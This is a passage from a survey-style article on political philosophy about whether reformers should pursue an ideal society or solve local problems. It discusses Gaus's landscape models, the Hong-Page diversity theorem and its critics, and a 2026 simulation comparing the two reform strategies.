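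Revision has benefits too. The market socialists now know something about voting on jobs that they could not have learned while markets allocated all of them. Whether the lesson was worth what they lost to learn it depends partly on whether they can still reach BMBM. If the voters who now control public goods refuse to return that control to officials, the society cannot use what it learned.

### Whether reformers need distances

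Wiens thought the complaint that Gaus's model leaves out the reasons behind a justice score applies to the mountain metaphor in general. A mountain has a height before anyone measures it, so a reader who pictures societies as mountains may not ask how the philosopher arrived at the scores.

In Wiens's own model, a philosopher looking for the ideal resembles a shopper with a budget. The shopper ranks the goods, crosses out those that cost too much and takes the best of the rest. The philosopher ranks possible societies and crosses out those that don't fit certain assumptions, for instance about human motives or technology. Wiens writes the result as a set:

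C(R, S) = {x in S : x R y for every y in S}

S is the set of societies that fit the assumptions, and "x R y" means that x ranks at least as high as y. The ideal societies are the members of S that rank at least as high as every other member. The formula contains no distances, and it doesn't need justice scores because it only requires comparisons between pairs.

Gaus had avoided building his model on such comparisons because they can run in a circle. If people rank society x above y, y above z and z above x, none of the three is the best. Wiens replied that a philosopher could require rankings without circles, which is a weaker assumption than a numerical scale of justice. He compared Gaus's scores to the United Nations' Human Development Index, for which statisticians calculate Angola's score from Angolan data alone.

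Wiens argued that an ideal is only the best of the societies that fit the philosopher's assumptions. He applied this to Gaus's own proposal, an "Open Society" in which people with different ideals can live together and learn from one another. Gaus had argued that such a society would accommodate disagreement better than the alternatives, and Wiens thought this was the same kind of reasoning Rawls had used to defend an ideal.

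Gaus answered that this makes ideals too easy to find, because even a list of terrible societies has a best member. Rawls asked, after a century of war and the Holocaust, whether a reasonably just society was possible at all, and learning that some society ranked first on a list would not have reassured him. Gaus thought Wiens's method also made ideals too hard to find, since a philosopher would have to compare a candidate with every other possible society. Plato in the *Republic* and Thomas More in *Utopia* instead each imagined a society whose members treated one another justly, and called it ideal without ranking the alternatives.

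Gaus's main answer was that people who want to build an ideal society have to start from the one they have. He compared them to a manufacturer looking for a better product. Most of the firm's research teams make small changes to the existing design, because they can judge the results fairly well. But the firm may get stuck with a design that no small change can improve, as Sony's teams did with the Betamax recorder, so it might also fund a few teams to try something radical, such as laser discs. The firm can't list all possible products and choose the best, because it doesn't yet have designs for many of them. It needs to know which designs are close to what it already makes, and Gaus thought reformers need the same kind of information about societies.

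Gaus thought philosophers could drop the mountain metaphor once they had the model, and he pointed to game theory as an example. Game theory grew partly out of war games played on boards, but its "players" and "moves" now have exact definitions that don't refer to board games.

Gaus was right that reformers have a starting point and that Wiens's formula leaves it out. But the distances in Gaus's own model come from an observer's ordering, and in the BMMM example changing the ordering alone removed the conflict. Reformers could include the starting point without measuring similarity by using Wiens's formula to rank whole sequences of reforms, so that the drawbacks and risks of each route would count directly. They would still have to predict where each sequence led, and Gaus's argument rests on the difficulty of doing that. Wiens has since written a book on idealistic thinking, *The Best and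 the Rest* (2024).

### Why solving problems may not be enough

In his 2020 article, Barrett argues that it also doesn't work for reformers to forget about ideals and just deal with the injustices they can see, as someone persuaded by Gaus might suggest. Because institutions interact, two good solutions can be bad together. For example, generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, but new arrivals could make the programmes cost more than the country can afford.

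The order of reforms also matters. Even if the two policies would work well together, voters might stop supporting generous welfare if their country opened its borders first. Barrett calls this "transitional complexity". An early reform can create an interest group strong enough to block later ones, which is a common cause of lock-in. It can also provoke a backlash, as the American prohibition of alcohol did.

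Barrett concludes that landscape models are also flawed, because Gaus and Page assume that a society makes progress toward the ideal by becoming more like it. Barrett measures progress by how likely a society is to reach the ideal and how long it will take, which can give different results. In Gaus's example, a vote on public goods makes the society more like DMDD. But if rich people came to dominate that vote, as the market socialist fears, they could use their new power to prevent a vote on incomes. The society would then be one change closer to the ideal but much less likely to reach it, and even a map with a perfectly accurate score for every state would not show this.

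To steer by an ideal, people must know which societies they could eventually reach, which of those is the most just, and which steps taken now would lead to it. Gaus argued mainly that people lack the second kind of knowledge, and Wiens, in earlier work, that they lack the first. Barrett thinks people lack all three, or at least aren't confident enough in what they know to justify giving up a more certain improvement.

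Barrett proposes that reformers look for changes that make a society "better at getting better". A reform could do this by helping people learn about how institutions work, by keeping other options open, or by making it easier to keep policies that succeed and drop those that fail. A government might therefore choose a policy it expects to be slightly less just than another if it would learn more from it. Barrett describes two ways to organise such learning. Voters can treat national reforms as experiments and review the results, or regions can try different policies at the same time and copy what works.

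An obvious objection is that the society best at improving itself may be as hard to identify as the most just one. Barrett replies that reformers don't have to identify it. They can look for existing obstacles to improvement, such as rich people's influence over which policies survive, and try to reduce them.

This reply solves only part of the problem. Barrett wants reforms that make improvement faster and more likely "indefinitely into the future", and nobody can check that within a few years. A rule that makes laws easier to change might help reformers for a decade and then help someone who wants to undo their work. Barrett accepts that flexibility isn't always good and that people should sometimes lock in a successful solution. But choosing what to lock in requires some of the long-range foresight that he says people lack. His proposal has an advantage over an ideal mainly where people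 can see the benefit early, for example when a government starts measuring the effects of its policies for the first time.

Barrett's argument also assumes that institutions are only moderately interdependent. If every institution strongly affected every other, even small reforms would have unpredictable results, and people would learn little from experiments. He doubts that the world is like this, because societies are fairly stable and many past reforms have worked. He cites the social scientist Herbert Simon's idea of a "nearly decomposable" system, whose parts are almost independent in the short run. Such a system resembles the NK landscapes with separate blocks.

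### Whether a provisional ideal can guide reform

Jones agrees with Gaus that nobody can identify the ideal, but thinks Sen went too far in calling it irrelevant. He argues that if philosophers could accurately describe the most just society possible, reformers would have good reason to read the description. He gives the example of a medical student who wants to serve the poor. The student could do more good today by leaving medical school to volunteer full-time at a homeless shelter, but would then never become a doctor. Jones also notes that reformers could settle for any of several very just societies, just as a climber might be content with any peak over 8,000 metres.

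Many people have become doctors, so the medical student can find out how long the training takes, how many students fail and what doctors do. Reformers lack this kind of information because nobody has reached an ideal society. Jones accepts this, and concludes that belief in any particular ideal rests on faith. An ideal can give people hope when the immediate prospects for justice are poor, but they cannot reasonably expect everyone else to pursue it.

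Carroll offers a more ambitious defence in *Dynamic Ideal Theory*, a dissertation that Simmons supervised at the University of Virginia. He agrees with the critics that a fixed ideal is inadequate, because theorists know too little and the social world never stops changing. He proposes a dynamic ideal, which people revise as circumstances and their knowledge change. In 2022 Carroll defended this idea in a direct reply to Barrett. He accepted that many ideal theorists had underestimated complexity, but thought they had several ways of coping with it that together were good enough. He also argued that the landscape's own movement is a decisive objection only to a fixed ideal.

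Barrett answers in his 2026 survey that admitting an ideal will change doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue it. If people expect to change their ideal before they reach it, they should hesitate to accept a definite loss now for the current version. The steps they take toward it may also make the next version harder to reach. He quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected to fixed political aims on similar grounds in the 1940s.

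Other philosophers have suggested describing only part of the ideal, such as a few features that any perfectly just society would have. Barrett replies that people can identify the obvious features without a theory of the ideal. They know that a just society would have no slavery because slavery is a grave injustice. The less obvious features depend on what the rest of the society is like. For example, whether a perfectly just society would have affirmative action may depend on whether it could fully remove inequalities of background.

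Carroll and Barrett both expect people to revise their goals, and Barrett accepts that thinking about an ideal can help people find other goals worth pursuing. But they disagree about whether a provisional ideal can justify a loss, which depends on what kind of revision people expect. Suppose the market socialists are unsure whether the ideal is DMDD or DMBD, where officials distribute incomes. A vote on jobs is part of both, so they could introduce it before choosing between them, provided the early vote didn't make either harder to reach. If they are unsure whether the ideal is DMDD or BMBM, the same reform would take them toward one and away from the other, so they would have a much weaker reason to accept a loss for it.

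## Whether diverse perspectives find better societies

A reformer stuck on a local peak may be able to get off it without an ideal, by talking to someone who sees the options differently. Gaus suggested this when he reordered the market socialist's five societies and The Choice disappeared. Page and the economist Lu Hong had already built a model of how people with different perspectives get one another unstuck. Gaus adopted much of it, but he doubted it would work as well for justice as it does for engineering.

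### Where everyone is stuck

In the invented country with banks but no land register or courts, an official who changes one institution at a time is stuck at a value of 55. Suppose a judge sees the register and the courts as a single system for settling who owns what, so she only considers changing both at once. From the same state, she reaches the ideal in one step.

The judge is a poor reformer on her own. She never thinks about the banks, and if the country has courts but no register, her only idea is to swap one for the other, which makes things slightly worse. The table gives the average value each of them reaches from the eight possible starting points.

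| Reformer | States where the reformer is stuck | Average value reached |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 010, 111 | 88.75 |
| Judge | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 65.25 |
| Both, taking turns | 111 | 100 |

A group gets stuck only where all its members get stuck, so its local peaks are the ones they all share. The official and the judge share only the ideal. Two officials would average 88.75, the same as one, because the second would stop wherever the first did. The country therefore gains more by adding the judge than by adding another official, even though the official is a much better reformer than the judge.

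The result depends on the judge and the official agreeing on what a new state is worth. When the judge proposes a register and courts, the official has to recognise that the new state is worth 100.

### The theorem of 2004

Hong and Page published a general version in 2004 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their theorem makes these assumptions about a problem and the people searching for its solution:

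1. Everyone gives each state the same value, one state is the best, and everyone can recognise an improvement.
2. Nobody ever makes things worse, and nobody gains by searching again from the place where they stopped.
3. Even the best searcher fails to reach the ideal from some starting points.
4. From every state except the ideal, at least one searcher can find an improvement.
5. One searcher does better on average than any other.
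6. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

Searchers are then drawn at random from a population that can supply any number of copies of each searcher. The conclusion is that, with probability one, there is some group size n and some larger pool for which n randomly drawn searchers do better together than the n best searchers in the pool.

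Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and Page later wrote that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. Universities cited the theorem to support diversity policies, and a brief to the US Supreme Court relied on it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, used it to argue that ordinary citizens who deliberate together can make better decisions than a few experts.

For a society, the most demanding assumption is that someone can always improve on a state that isn't ideal. This rules out a country being in a trap that nobody there knows how to escape.

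### Dice and clones

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Her example has six searchers, numbered like the faces of a die, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws select the random group, which has a better than 99.9% chance of including all six. Ten thousand throws select the pool, which will contain well over a thousand copies of number 1. The fifty best searchers in the pool are therefore all copies of number 1, and together they do no better than a single copy.

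The theorem compares a team, including its best member, with that member alone. It also assumes that the team always succeeds and that no member always succeeds alone. Page suggested that employers should keep the theorem in mind when hiring. Thompson replied that employers can't hire clones, and that people who work together divide up the work, whereas ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall.

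Thompson also found that the published theorem fails when two states can have the same value, because one searcher may move the group from b to c while another moves it back, and neither move is an improvement. Adding a condition that rules out ties repairs the proof.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows that a version of the theorem without clones or probability follows from the assumptions in a few lines. It also points out that the assumptions imply a much stronger conclusion than Hong and Page's, namely that a large enough random group will always find the best possible answer and unanimously agree on it. If the assumptions held for political institutions, a large enough random assembly would therefore design the perfectly just society.

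The theorem would be more surprising if a group could beat the best searcher without including that searcher. Romaniega offers the following example in which the group can't.

| State | Value | Searcher 1 moves to | Searcher 2 moves to | Searcher 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Searcher 1 has the highest individual average, 0.75. Starting from a or b, searchers 2 and 3 together reach c, while searcher 1 gets no farther than b. Starting from c, the pair stays there, while searcher 1 goes on to the ideal. The pair averages about 0.81, so it beats searcher 1 by the theorem's measure. Romaniega's example therefore supports the idea he was criticising, although the pair never finds the ideal unless it starts there.

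Defenders of the theorem have mostly replied that its critics misunderstand its purpose. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn called Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and said that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. In the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave* (2024), Landemore and Sakai answer that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises, and that this one is still useful because it contradicts most people's faith in experts. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem as mathematics, but it doesn't show whether a real assembly satisfies the premises.

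### Diversity, randomness or expertise

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which doesn't need all the conditions of the theorem. Its landscape is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100. Each searcher has three numbers. A searcher with 4, 12 and 5, for example, looks four points ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with twelve and five, and repeats the cycle until none of the three leads anywhere higher.

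In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with numbers from 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 different searchers. They compared groups of nine random searchers with groups of the nine searchers that had the highest individual scores. Across 1,000 landscapes, the random groups reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the top scorers. The random group did better on 97.6% of the landscapes.

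The top scorers do worse as a group because they are so alike. On one landscape, all nine used both 4 and 12, so most of them could add little to what the others had tried.

Thompson reproduced the original result but thought that the random groups won because they were random. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity scores, they did worse than the median random group. But the score, which came from Hong and Page, compares two searchers' numbers position by position, so it counts 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 as completely different even though both searchers look the same distances ahead. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different numbers as possible, without any random choice, and these groups beat the random ones. The advantage therefore seems to come from having a wide range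 of moves. The judge likewise helps the official by contributing a move that the official never considers.

On a random landscape, the top scorers in this simulation are lucky rather than expert, because the numbers that score well on one landscape are no more likely than others to score well on the next. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother by choosing random heights only every few points and drawing straight lines between them. Once the random points were more than about four apart on average, groups of top scorers beat random groups, though by a small margin (0.760 to 0.756 at a spacing of six). Skill also carried over from one landscape to another, as expected of experts. The random groups regained the lead when searchers could look farther ahead. At a spacing of eight, this happened once the numbers could go up to 24.

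These results do not fit Gaus's argument well, because diverse groups have their clearest advantage on fully random landscapes, where people could not judge even the societies most similar to their own.

Landemore and Sakai tried to settle the matter by reviewing 2,662 works that cite Hong and Page's paper or Page's book about it. They found ten later studies that repeated or mathematically analysed the original model. In nearly all the simulations, diverse groups did better when problems were unpredictable. When problems were predictable, groups of the best performers beat diverse groups if members took turns. If everyone searched at once and the group adopted the best result, the findings ranged from no difference to an advantage for the best performers.

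A group can also mix experts with randomly chosen members. Holman, Berger and colleagues looked for the best mixture in *Diversity and Democracy* (2018). According to Landemore and Sakai's account of the results, experts should make up about 90% of a group whose members take turns and about 45% of one whose members search together, except on the least predictable landscapes, where diverse groups do best.

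Five of the seven replications used variants of the same simulation, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The main exception is *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022). According to Landemore and Sakai, one of the paper's models represents each possible solution as a string of yes-or-no features, and diverse groups had no advantage in it. The best performers did better when every search began at the same point, and neither kind of group did better when the starting points were random. The NK model also represents societies as strings of yes-or-no features, so this result may be more relevant to institutions than the results from the ring.

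### The diversity dilemma

Gaus accepted that people with other perspectives can sometimes free someone who is stuck, and called this the Fundamental Diversity Insight. But he thought the same differences that make other people useful also make them hard to understand, which he called the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma.

Page illustrates the problem with a university that has to decide who teaches which class, what professors earn and which students get into each class. In one arrangement, professors vote on teaching, administrators set salaries and students vote on places. In another, markets determine both teaching and salaries, and administrators allocate places. Someone who classifies universities by how many decisions administrators make will see these two as neighbours, because administrators make one decision in each, but someone who counts the differences will see that all three decisions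 are made differently.

The first person can therefore suggest the second arrangement as a small step. The other person sees it as a leap to a university where nobody has the habits or knowledge the new rules require, and has no good way to judge it. As a group adds perspectives, it has more neighbouring states to consider, but a growing share of them are outside any given member's neighbourhood.

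The simulated searchers never have this problem, because they can see the exact height of any point they look at. The simulation also assumes that they share a value function, so they always agree about which of two points is higher. But Gaus's perspectives include standards of justice, so two people may disagree about whether a proposal is an improvement even when they agree about all its effects. If the judge prefers courts and the official prefers banks on principle, each may keep reversing the other's reforms, like the two countries that couldn't settle on a product standard.

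Landemore and Sakai describe a 2023 study by Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer that tested whether diverse groups can cope with misunderstanding. The study added errors to what searchers told one another. Diverse groups still did better than groups of the best performers on unpredictable problems. But when members took turns, the best performers did better on moderately predictable problems, and errors were more likely to spread through the group than when everyone searched at once. This is some evidence that diverse groups can do well despite poor communication. But Gaus worried about people who hear a proposal correctly and dismiss it as mad or immoral, which is a much greater obstacle than an error in the message.

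### Four ways around it

Page has considered four ways to rescue the diverse group, and concedes that none of them fully answers Gaus.

The simplest approach is to find an oracle, a reliable way to find out the value of any proposal, however strange. Programmers can run their code and engineers can test a wing, but a society can't try out a complete set of institutions to measure their value.

People could instead vote on which of two states is better. The eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem shows when this works. If 101 people judge independently, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right when each person has a 55% chance, but only about a 16% chance when each has a 45% chance. Voters would need to be better than a coin toss at judging distant societies, and Gaus's argument gives a reason to doubt that they are.

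A group could also average its members' estimates. For any set of estimates, where "error" means the square of the distance from the truth and "spread" means the average squared distance from the group's own average:

error of the group's average = average error of the members − spread of their estimates

Suppose a society has a true value of 60, and three people estimate it at 40, 70 and 100. Their average squared error is 700 and the variance of their estimates is 600, so the squared error of the group's average estimate is the difference, 100. If they instead estimate 80, 90 and 100, their average squared error is about 967 and the variance is about 67, so the group's squared error is 900. Averaging cancels mistakes that people make in different directions, but not mistakes they share. Gaus noted that social science mostly describes economies where markets supply private goods, so experts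 on a society without such markets could easily all be wrong in the same way.

Page suggests giving more weight to people for whom the proposed state is close. This would help if closeness came from experience, as it might for someone who had lived under similar rules. But the person who classifies universities by their number of administrative decisions has no experience of the market-run university that seems close. Their estimate would get extra weight only because of how they sort the options.

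Finally, distance may not impair judgement at all. Page imagines a production team that has provisionally set a television comedy in Boston. Someone who thinks geographically suggests Providence, and someone who thinks alphabetically suggests Boulder, Colorado. Boulder is much farther from Boston, but the team can judge it just as easily. Page thinks large social reforms are more like rewriting long stretches of an organism's DNA. Biologists may be able to predict the effects of altering one or two well-understood genes, but they have little idea what a wholesale rewrite would do.

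An organisation could still use these methods for the parts of a reform that resemble choosing a city. Other countries' experience with a policy is a partial oracle, and people can often compare two versions of a familiar tax. The methods all fail at once mainly when a proposal combines many unfamiliar institutions, as most ideals do.

### Longer leaps and bargains

Page also argues that a society may need longer leaps on a more rugged landscape, and that their results are harder to predict. Prediction is easy on a smooth landscape, but a society there never needs to look so far.

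Other kinds of search can adapt to how rugged the landscape is. Computer scientists use a method called simulated annealing, which searches widely on rugged problems and narrowly on smooth ones. In biological evolution, a population on a rugged landscape keeps more variety, because a mutation that helps one organism may harm another. Page doubts that a society would get any signal of how widely to search. People who have stopped finding improvements could be at the ideal, or on a low peak that they can leave only by changing four institutions at once.

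The philosopher Ryan Muldoon has suggested that a society could make long leaps, without anyone having to judge the whole leap, if people with different perspectives bargained over reforms. Suppose one person wants to change institutions A and B, another wants to change A and C, and a third wants to change A and D. If they agree to combine their demands, the society changes all four institutions, although nobody has to think about more than two. Each person must tolerate changes whose purpose they don't understand.

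This lets a society make changes as large as it needs, but it doesn't help people foresee how those changes will interact. Four institutions form six pairs, and the bargainers have considered only three of them (A with B, C and D). Nobody has asked how B, C and D will affect one another. If those interactions are weak, the bargain is an easy way to escape a local peak, but if they are strong, the society has made a large change without examining half of the possible conflicts. Bargaining would therefore work best when people can reverse a part of the deal that goes wrong.

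Page's conclusion is close to Gaus's. Page thinks the landscape is gaining peaks as the world becomes more interdependent, and he would rather societies develop various ways to find nearby improvements than pursue a moving target.

### The Open Society

Gaus's response to the dilemma was the Open Society, where people can learn even from opponents they will never understand. He imagined a radical atheist who thinks evangelical Christians are mentally ill, and an evangelical who dismisses the atheist just as firmly. The evangelical may still listen to a Roman Catholic scientist, who exchanges ideas with a broad-minded secular scientist, who in turn talks to the atheist. An idea can then pass between the atheist and the evangelical through the two scientists, even though neither would have accepted it directly from the other.

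Markets, democracy, individual liberties and overlapping local jurisdictions help such chains form by letting different groups experiment and influence one another. Gaus rejected the alternative of separate communities of like-minded people because their members would lose contact with the critics who could show them their mistakes. He concluded, to his own surprise, that people who most want to know what justice is have strong reasons to live with people who are wrong about it.

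Ideas are likely to get lost along a chain. If, hypothetically, half of the useful ideas got through each of the three links, only one in eight would get from the atheist to the evangelical. Gaus expected a diverse society to have many crossing chains, which would help, but he claimed only that they reduce the dilemma. Slow or patchy copying may even have advantages. In the simulations in *Better than best* (Wu 2024), groups whose members adopted a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one they knew. A plausible reason is that groups that always copy the best solution become uniform too soon.

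People in an Open Society don't need to share every rule. Gaus thought vegetarians could hold one another to a rule against eating meat without holding anyone else to it. In the 1960s, American students could adopt new rules about sex while much of the country kept the old ones. But they couldn't change the rules of property by themselves, because people can hardly deal with one another unless they share rules about property, truthfulness and physical harm.

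For these basic rules, Gaus relied on what he called the socially eligible set, which contains every version of a rule that all, or nearly all, members of a society have good enough reason to accept. Suppose there are four possible rules of property. If one group has good enough reason to accept only the first three and another only the last two, only the third is eligible. Legislators can improve a basic rule by moving from one eligible version to another. People can also change a rule gradually by reinterpreting it. When Gaus was a boy, few people objected if a mother smacked her child in a supermarket. Smacking later became unacceptable because people interpreted an existing rule against excessive violence more strictly.

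The eligible set of rules is an intersection, like the set of peaks where a diverse group is stuck, and both shrink as a society becomes more diverse. Improvements become easier to find because there are fewer shared peaks, but living together becomes harder because there are fewer shared rules. If no rule is left, the society loses the framework that lets its members learn from one another. The philosopher Fred D'Agostino raised this possibility, citing people who treat those with other social ideals as pariahs. Gaus agreed that the danger was serious but thought that national politics made it look worse than it was. Democrats and Republicans still shared many rules about property and bodily safety, and cooperated in neighbourhood organisations like his own. He wanted governments to let more of the deeply controversial questions be decided locally. He also accepted that some people would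 always refuse to live with others on shared terms.

Gaus returned to these doubts in his last book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), published after his death. The economist Friedrich Hayek had feared that an open society conflicts with people's evolved tribal instincts, and that it is too complex for anyone to justify morally or for a democracy to govern. Gaus thought that Hayek had identified real problems but underestimated human morality, which evolved over a long history of cooperation. He argued that a complex society can still justify and govern itself, but that philosophers have to rethink what justification and self-government involve.

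Wiens objected that the Open Society is itself an ideal. Gaus replied that there may be several sets of institutions for accommodating disagreement that no alternative improves on, though none is the best. He was also describing conditions for a search while leaving open where it would lead.

Even so, the Open Society can require a sacrifice much like the one in The Choice. Suppose a party has just won an election and could impose its own view of justice on a controversial question, which by its own standards would be a clear and immediate improvement. Gaus would ask it to hold back, partly so that its members can go on learning from people they think are wrong. They would be giving up a gain they feel sure of for knowledge they may never gain. If holding back also keeps the peace now, the case for it is stronger than the case for pursuing a distant ideal, because they can observe that benefit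 without knowing where the search will end.

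## Simulated societies that pursue an ideal or solve problems

*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens 2026) uses a computer simulation to estimate how often problem solvers get stuck on a local peak and how much a society loses on the way to an ideal. Philosophers previously had little more than impressions of either risk. Hankins had written with Gaus about the diversity dilemma, Muldoon had suggested bargaining over reforms, and Wiens had doubted that reformers need to measure distances.

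History can't provide the numbers needed to compare the two strategies. Researchers would need two groups of people who agreed about every fact and value, differed only in strategy, and each kept to its own for generations. They would then have to repeat the comparison from many starting points, which only a simulation can do.

### Two rules on a grid

The landscape is a grid of 33 by 33 squares, so there are 1,089 social states. Each of the grid's two dimensions stands for one feature of a society. For example, one could run from direct democracy to personal dictatorship, and the other from free markets to central planning. A society can move to any of the eight squares around it. Opposite edges of the grid join up so that no society gets stuck in a corner. By the shortest route, the ideal is never more than sixteen steps away, and the average is eleven.

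A program puts between one and nineteen peaks at random places and makes one of them the highest. It then fills in the other values so that neighbouring squares never differ sharply. The values stay the same for the whole run.

The two strategies follow these rules:

- **Problem-solving:** Look at the eight neighbours and move to the one with the highest value. Stop if none is better than the present state.
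- **Ideal-oriented:** Find the three neighbours closest to the ideal and move to the best of those three, even if it is worse than the present state. Stop if no neighbour is closer to the ideal.

As an invented example, suppose a society has a value of 40 and the ideal is far to the east.

| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 44 | 43 | 38 |
| Centre | 45 | 40 (today) | 34 |
| South | 41 | 39 | 36 |

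A problem-solving society moves west and gains five points. An ideal-oriented society considers only the three squares on its eastern side and moves north-east, losing two points. A stricter rule would send it due east, where it would lose six. Hankins and colleagues thought the stricter rule was unfair to ideal theorists, who would surely avoid a bad area if they could see it ahead. They also rejected a rule that plans the whole route in advance, because most squares have hundreds of millions of possible paths to the ideal, too many for anyone to assess.

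The team made 500 landscapes for each of ten numbers of peaks (1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19). They started 250 societies of each type at random squares on every landscape, which gave 1.25 million journeys for each strategy. They also included societies that moved at random, which did worse than both other types on every measure.

### How often problem solvers get stuck

The table gives the main results and those of a second experiment in which some states were impossible to reach. Final values are percentages of the ideal's value.

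| Measure | Problem-solving | Ideal-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| **All states reachable** | | |
| Societies that reach the ideal | 35% | 100% |
| Average final value | 73% | 100% |
| Steps that lower the value | 0% | 17% |
| Share of the path spent below the starting value | 0% | 12% |
| **Some states unreachable** | | |
| Societies that reach the ideal | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value | 70% | 79% |
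| Steps that lower the value | 0% | 19% |
| Share of the path spent below the starting value | 0% | 15% |
| Societies that end below their starting value | 0% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the ideal-oriented societies all succeed because of how the team wrote the rule. Nothing blocks their way, and once they are next to the ideal, it is both the closest square and the best one. The losses along the way are more informative. If each step takes a generation, about one generation in six sees its society get worse, and about one in eight lives in a society worse than the one its ancestors started with. The team didn't measure how large these losses were.

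The figure of 73% for problem solvers is easy to misread. Hankins and colleagues describe it at one point as the average value of the lesser peaks where problem solvers get stuck. But by their own definition it is the average for all problem solvers, including the 35% who reach the ideal and score 100. The average for the other 65%, x, follows from this equation:

0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × x = 73

The answer is about 58. In a footnote, the team does the same calculation for the second experiment and gets 56. A society that gets stuck therefore falls about 42% short of the ideal's value, not the 27% a reader would infer from the text.

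Only 54% of problem solvers succeed when the landscape has a single peak, which is also surprising because all of them would succeed on a Mount Fuji landscape. According to another footnote, these single-peaked landscapes can include plains and plateaus, where a society's neighbours are no better than its present state. A problem solver stops there because it can only move to a better state, even if the slope up to the ideal begins two squares away.

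With more peaks, problem solvers are less likely to reach the ideal, but those that fail end up with much higher values. With one peak, the average final value is 59%, so the societies that fail must average only about 11%. With nine or more peaks, just 29% of problem solvers reach the ideal, but the average final value rises to 78%, so those that fail average about 69%.

The overall figures therefore combine two problems. Some societies finish on the wrong peak, as Simmons warned, while others get stuck on a plain after hardly climbing at all. Those on a plain might get moving again if they could try changes that made things neither better nor worse. In a version without flat ground, both strategies improved on every measure but one.

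The two strategies were almost equal on the average value of all the states along a path, so someone who cared only about the people living through the transition would have little reason to prefer either. The ideal-oriented strategy's advantage in this experiment goes mainly to the generations that live after the transition.

### When some societies are impossible

Some combinations of institutions may be impossible in practice. For example, a personal dictator might never leave markets alone. So the second experiment removed between 3% and 39% of the squares at random. Problem solvers choose from the neighbours that remain. An ideal-oriented society still considers the three squares closest to the ideal, and it stops for good if all three are missing.

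The ideal-oriented strategy is much more sensitive to these gaps. It reaches the ideal 98% of the time when 6% of the squares are missing, 77% when 18% are missing, and 39% when about a third are missing. The rate for problem solvers falls from 32% with 3% missing to 18% with 39% missing. The 67% in the table is an average over all thirteen levels of removal, so it depends on which levels the team chose to include. Someone who thinks few societies are impossible should expect a figure closer to 98%.

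Ideal-oriented societies also do worse when they fail, ending with an average value of about 37%, compared with 56% for problem solvers that fail. When a third of the squares are missing, 13% of ideal-oriented societies end up worse off than they began.

Part of this weakness comes from the rule, which makes these societies stop at a gap in the landscape instead of going around it. The team considered letting them choose from the three closest squares that still exist, but decided against it because a society could then move sideways or even backwards, and it would be hard to say in what sense it was following the ideal. If it could choose freely from all eight neighbours, it would behave much like a problem solver. Ideal theorists who want more flexibility therefore need to explain how far a society can turn away from the ideal while still pursuing it.

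Hankins and colleagues summarise the second experiment as a choice between two lotteries.

| Outcome | Problem-solving lottery | Ideal-oriented lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the ideal with few or no losses | 1 in 3 | 2 in 5 |
| Reaches the ideal after heavy losses | Never | About 1 in 4 |
| Falls short of the ideal | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Average final value if it falls short | About half of the ideal's | About 40% of the ideal's |
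| Lowest final value | 30% of the ideal's | Below 10% of the ideal's |

Some of these figures come from a sample of 100 paths for each strategy. In the sample, 78 ideal-oriented societies reached the ideal, and 32 of those took more than three downward steps. These 32 spent about a third of their steps going down and about a third below their starting value.

The lowest value of 30% for problem solvers also comes from the sample. It can't be a general minimum, because problem solvers who failed on landscapes with one peak in the first experiment averaged only about 11%. The sample makes problem solvers' failures look better than they are, with an average final value of 76% instead of 56%.

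An observer who cares only about the average final value would choose the ideal-oriented lottery, which averages 79% compared with 70% for the other. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose losses on several generations for an uncertain benefit could reasonably choose the other lottery. The team doesn't recommend either. They see the simulation as a way to show people what they are choosing between, and think the choice requires a moral judgement.

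### Assumptions that favour the ideal

In the first experiment, nearly everything that ideal theorists say about the world is true. The ideal-oriented societies know exactly where the ideal is, and it never moves. They face no obstacles and no sudden drops in value from one state to the next. All the societies agree about how good each state is. The second experiment changes only the assumption about obstacles.

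The simulated societies know where the ideal is, even though they can see only one step ahead. This may seem odd given Gaus's doubts about identifying the ideal. Hankins and colleagues answer that ideal theorists arrive at an ideal by reflecting on principles of justice, without surveying all the societies in between.

The results allow a rough estimate of how much this knowledge is worth. Randomly chosen starting states have an average value of about 24% of the ideal's. Suppose an ideal-oriented society has a probability q of being right about the ideal, and otherwise ends up somewhere no better than a random state. In the first experiment, it matches the problem solvers' average final value when:

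100q + 24(1 − q) = 73

This gives a q of about 0.64. If a mistaken ideal were still a fairly good society, with a value of 50%, the society would need to be right only 46% of the time. Few philosophers would claim even that much confidence in a complete description of the ideal, though they might for some of its features.

The simulated societies can't plan a route, unlike the reformers Simmons imagined. This assumption puts the ideal-oriented side at a disadvantage, because a society that could see the whole landscape might reach the ideal with smaller losses by taking a longer route.

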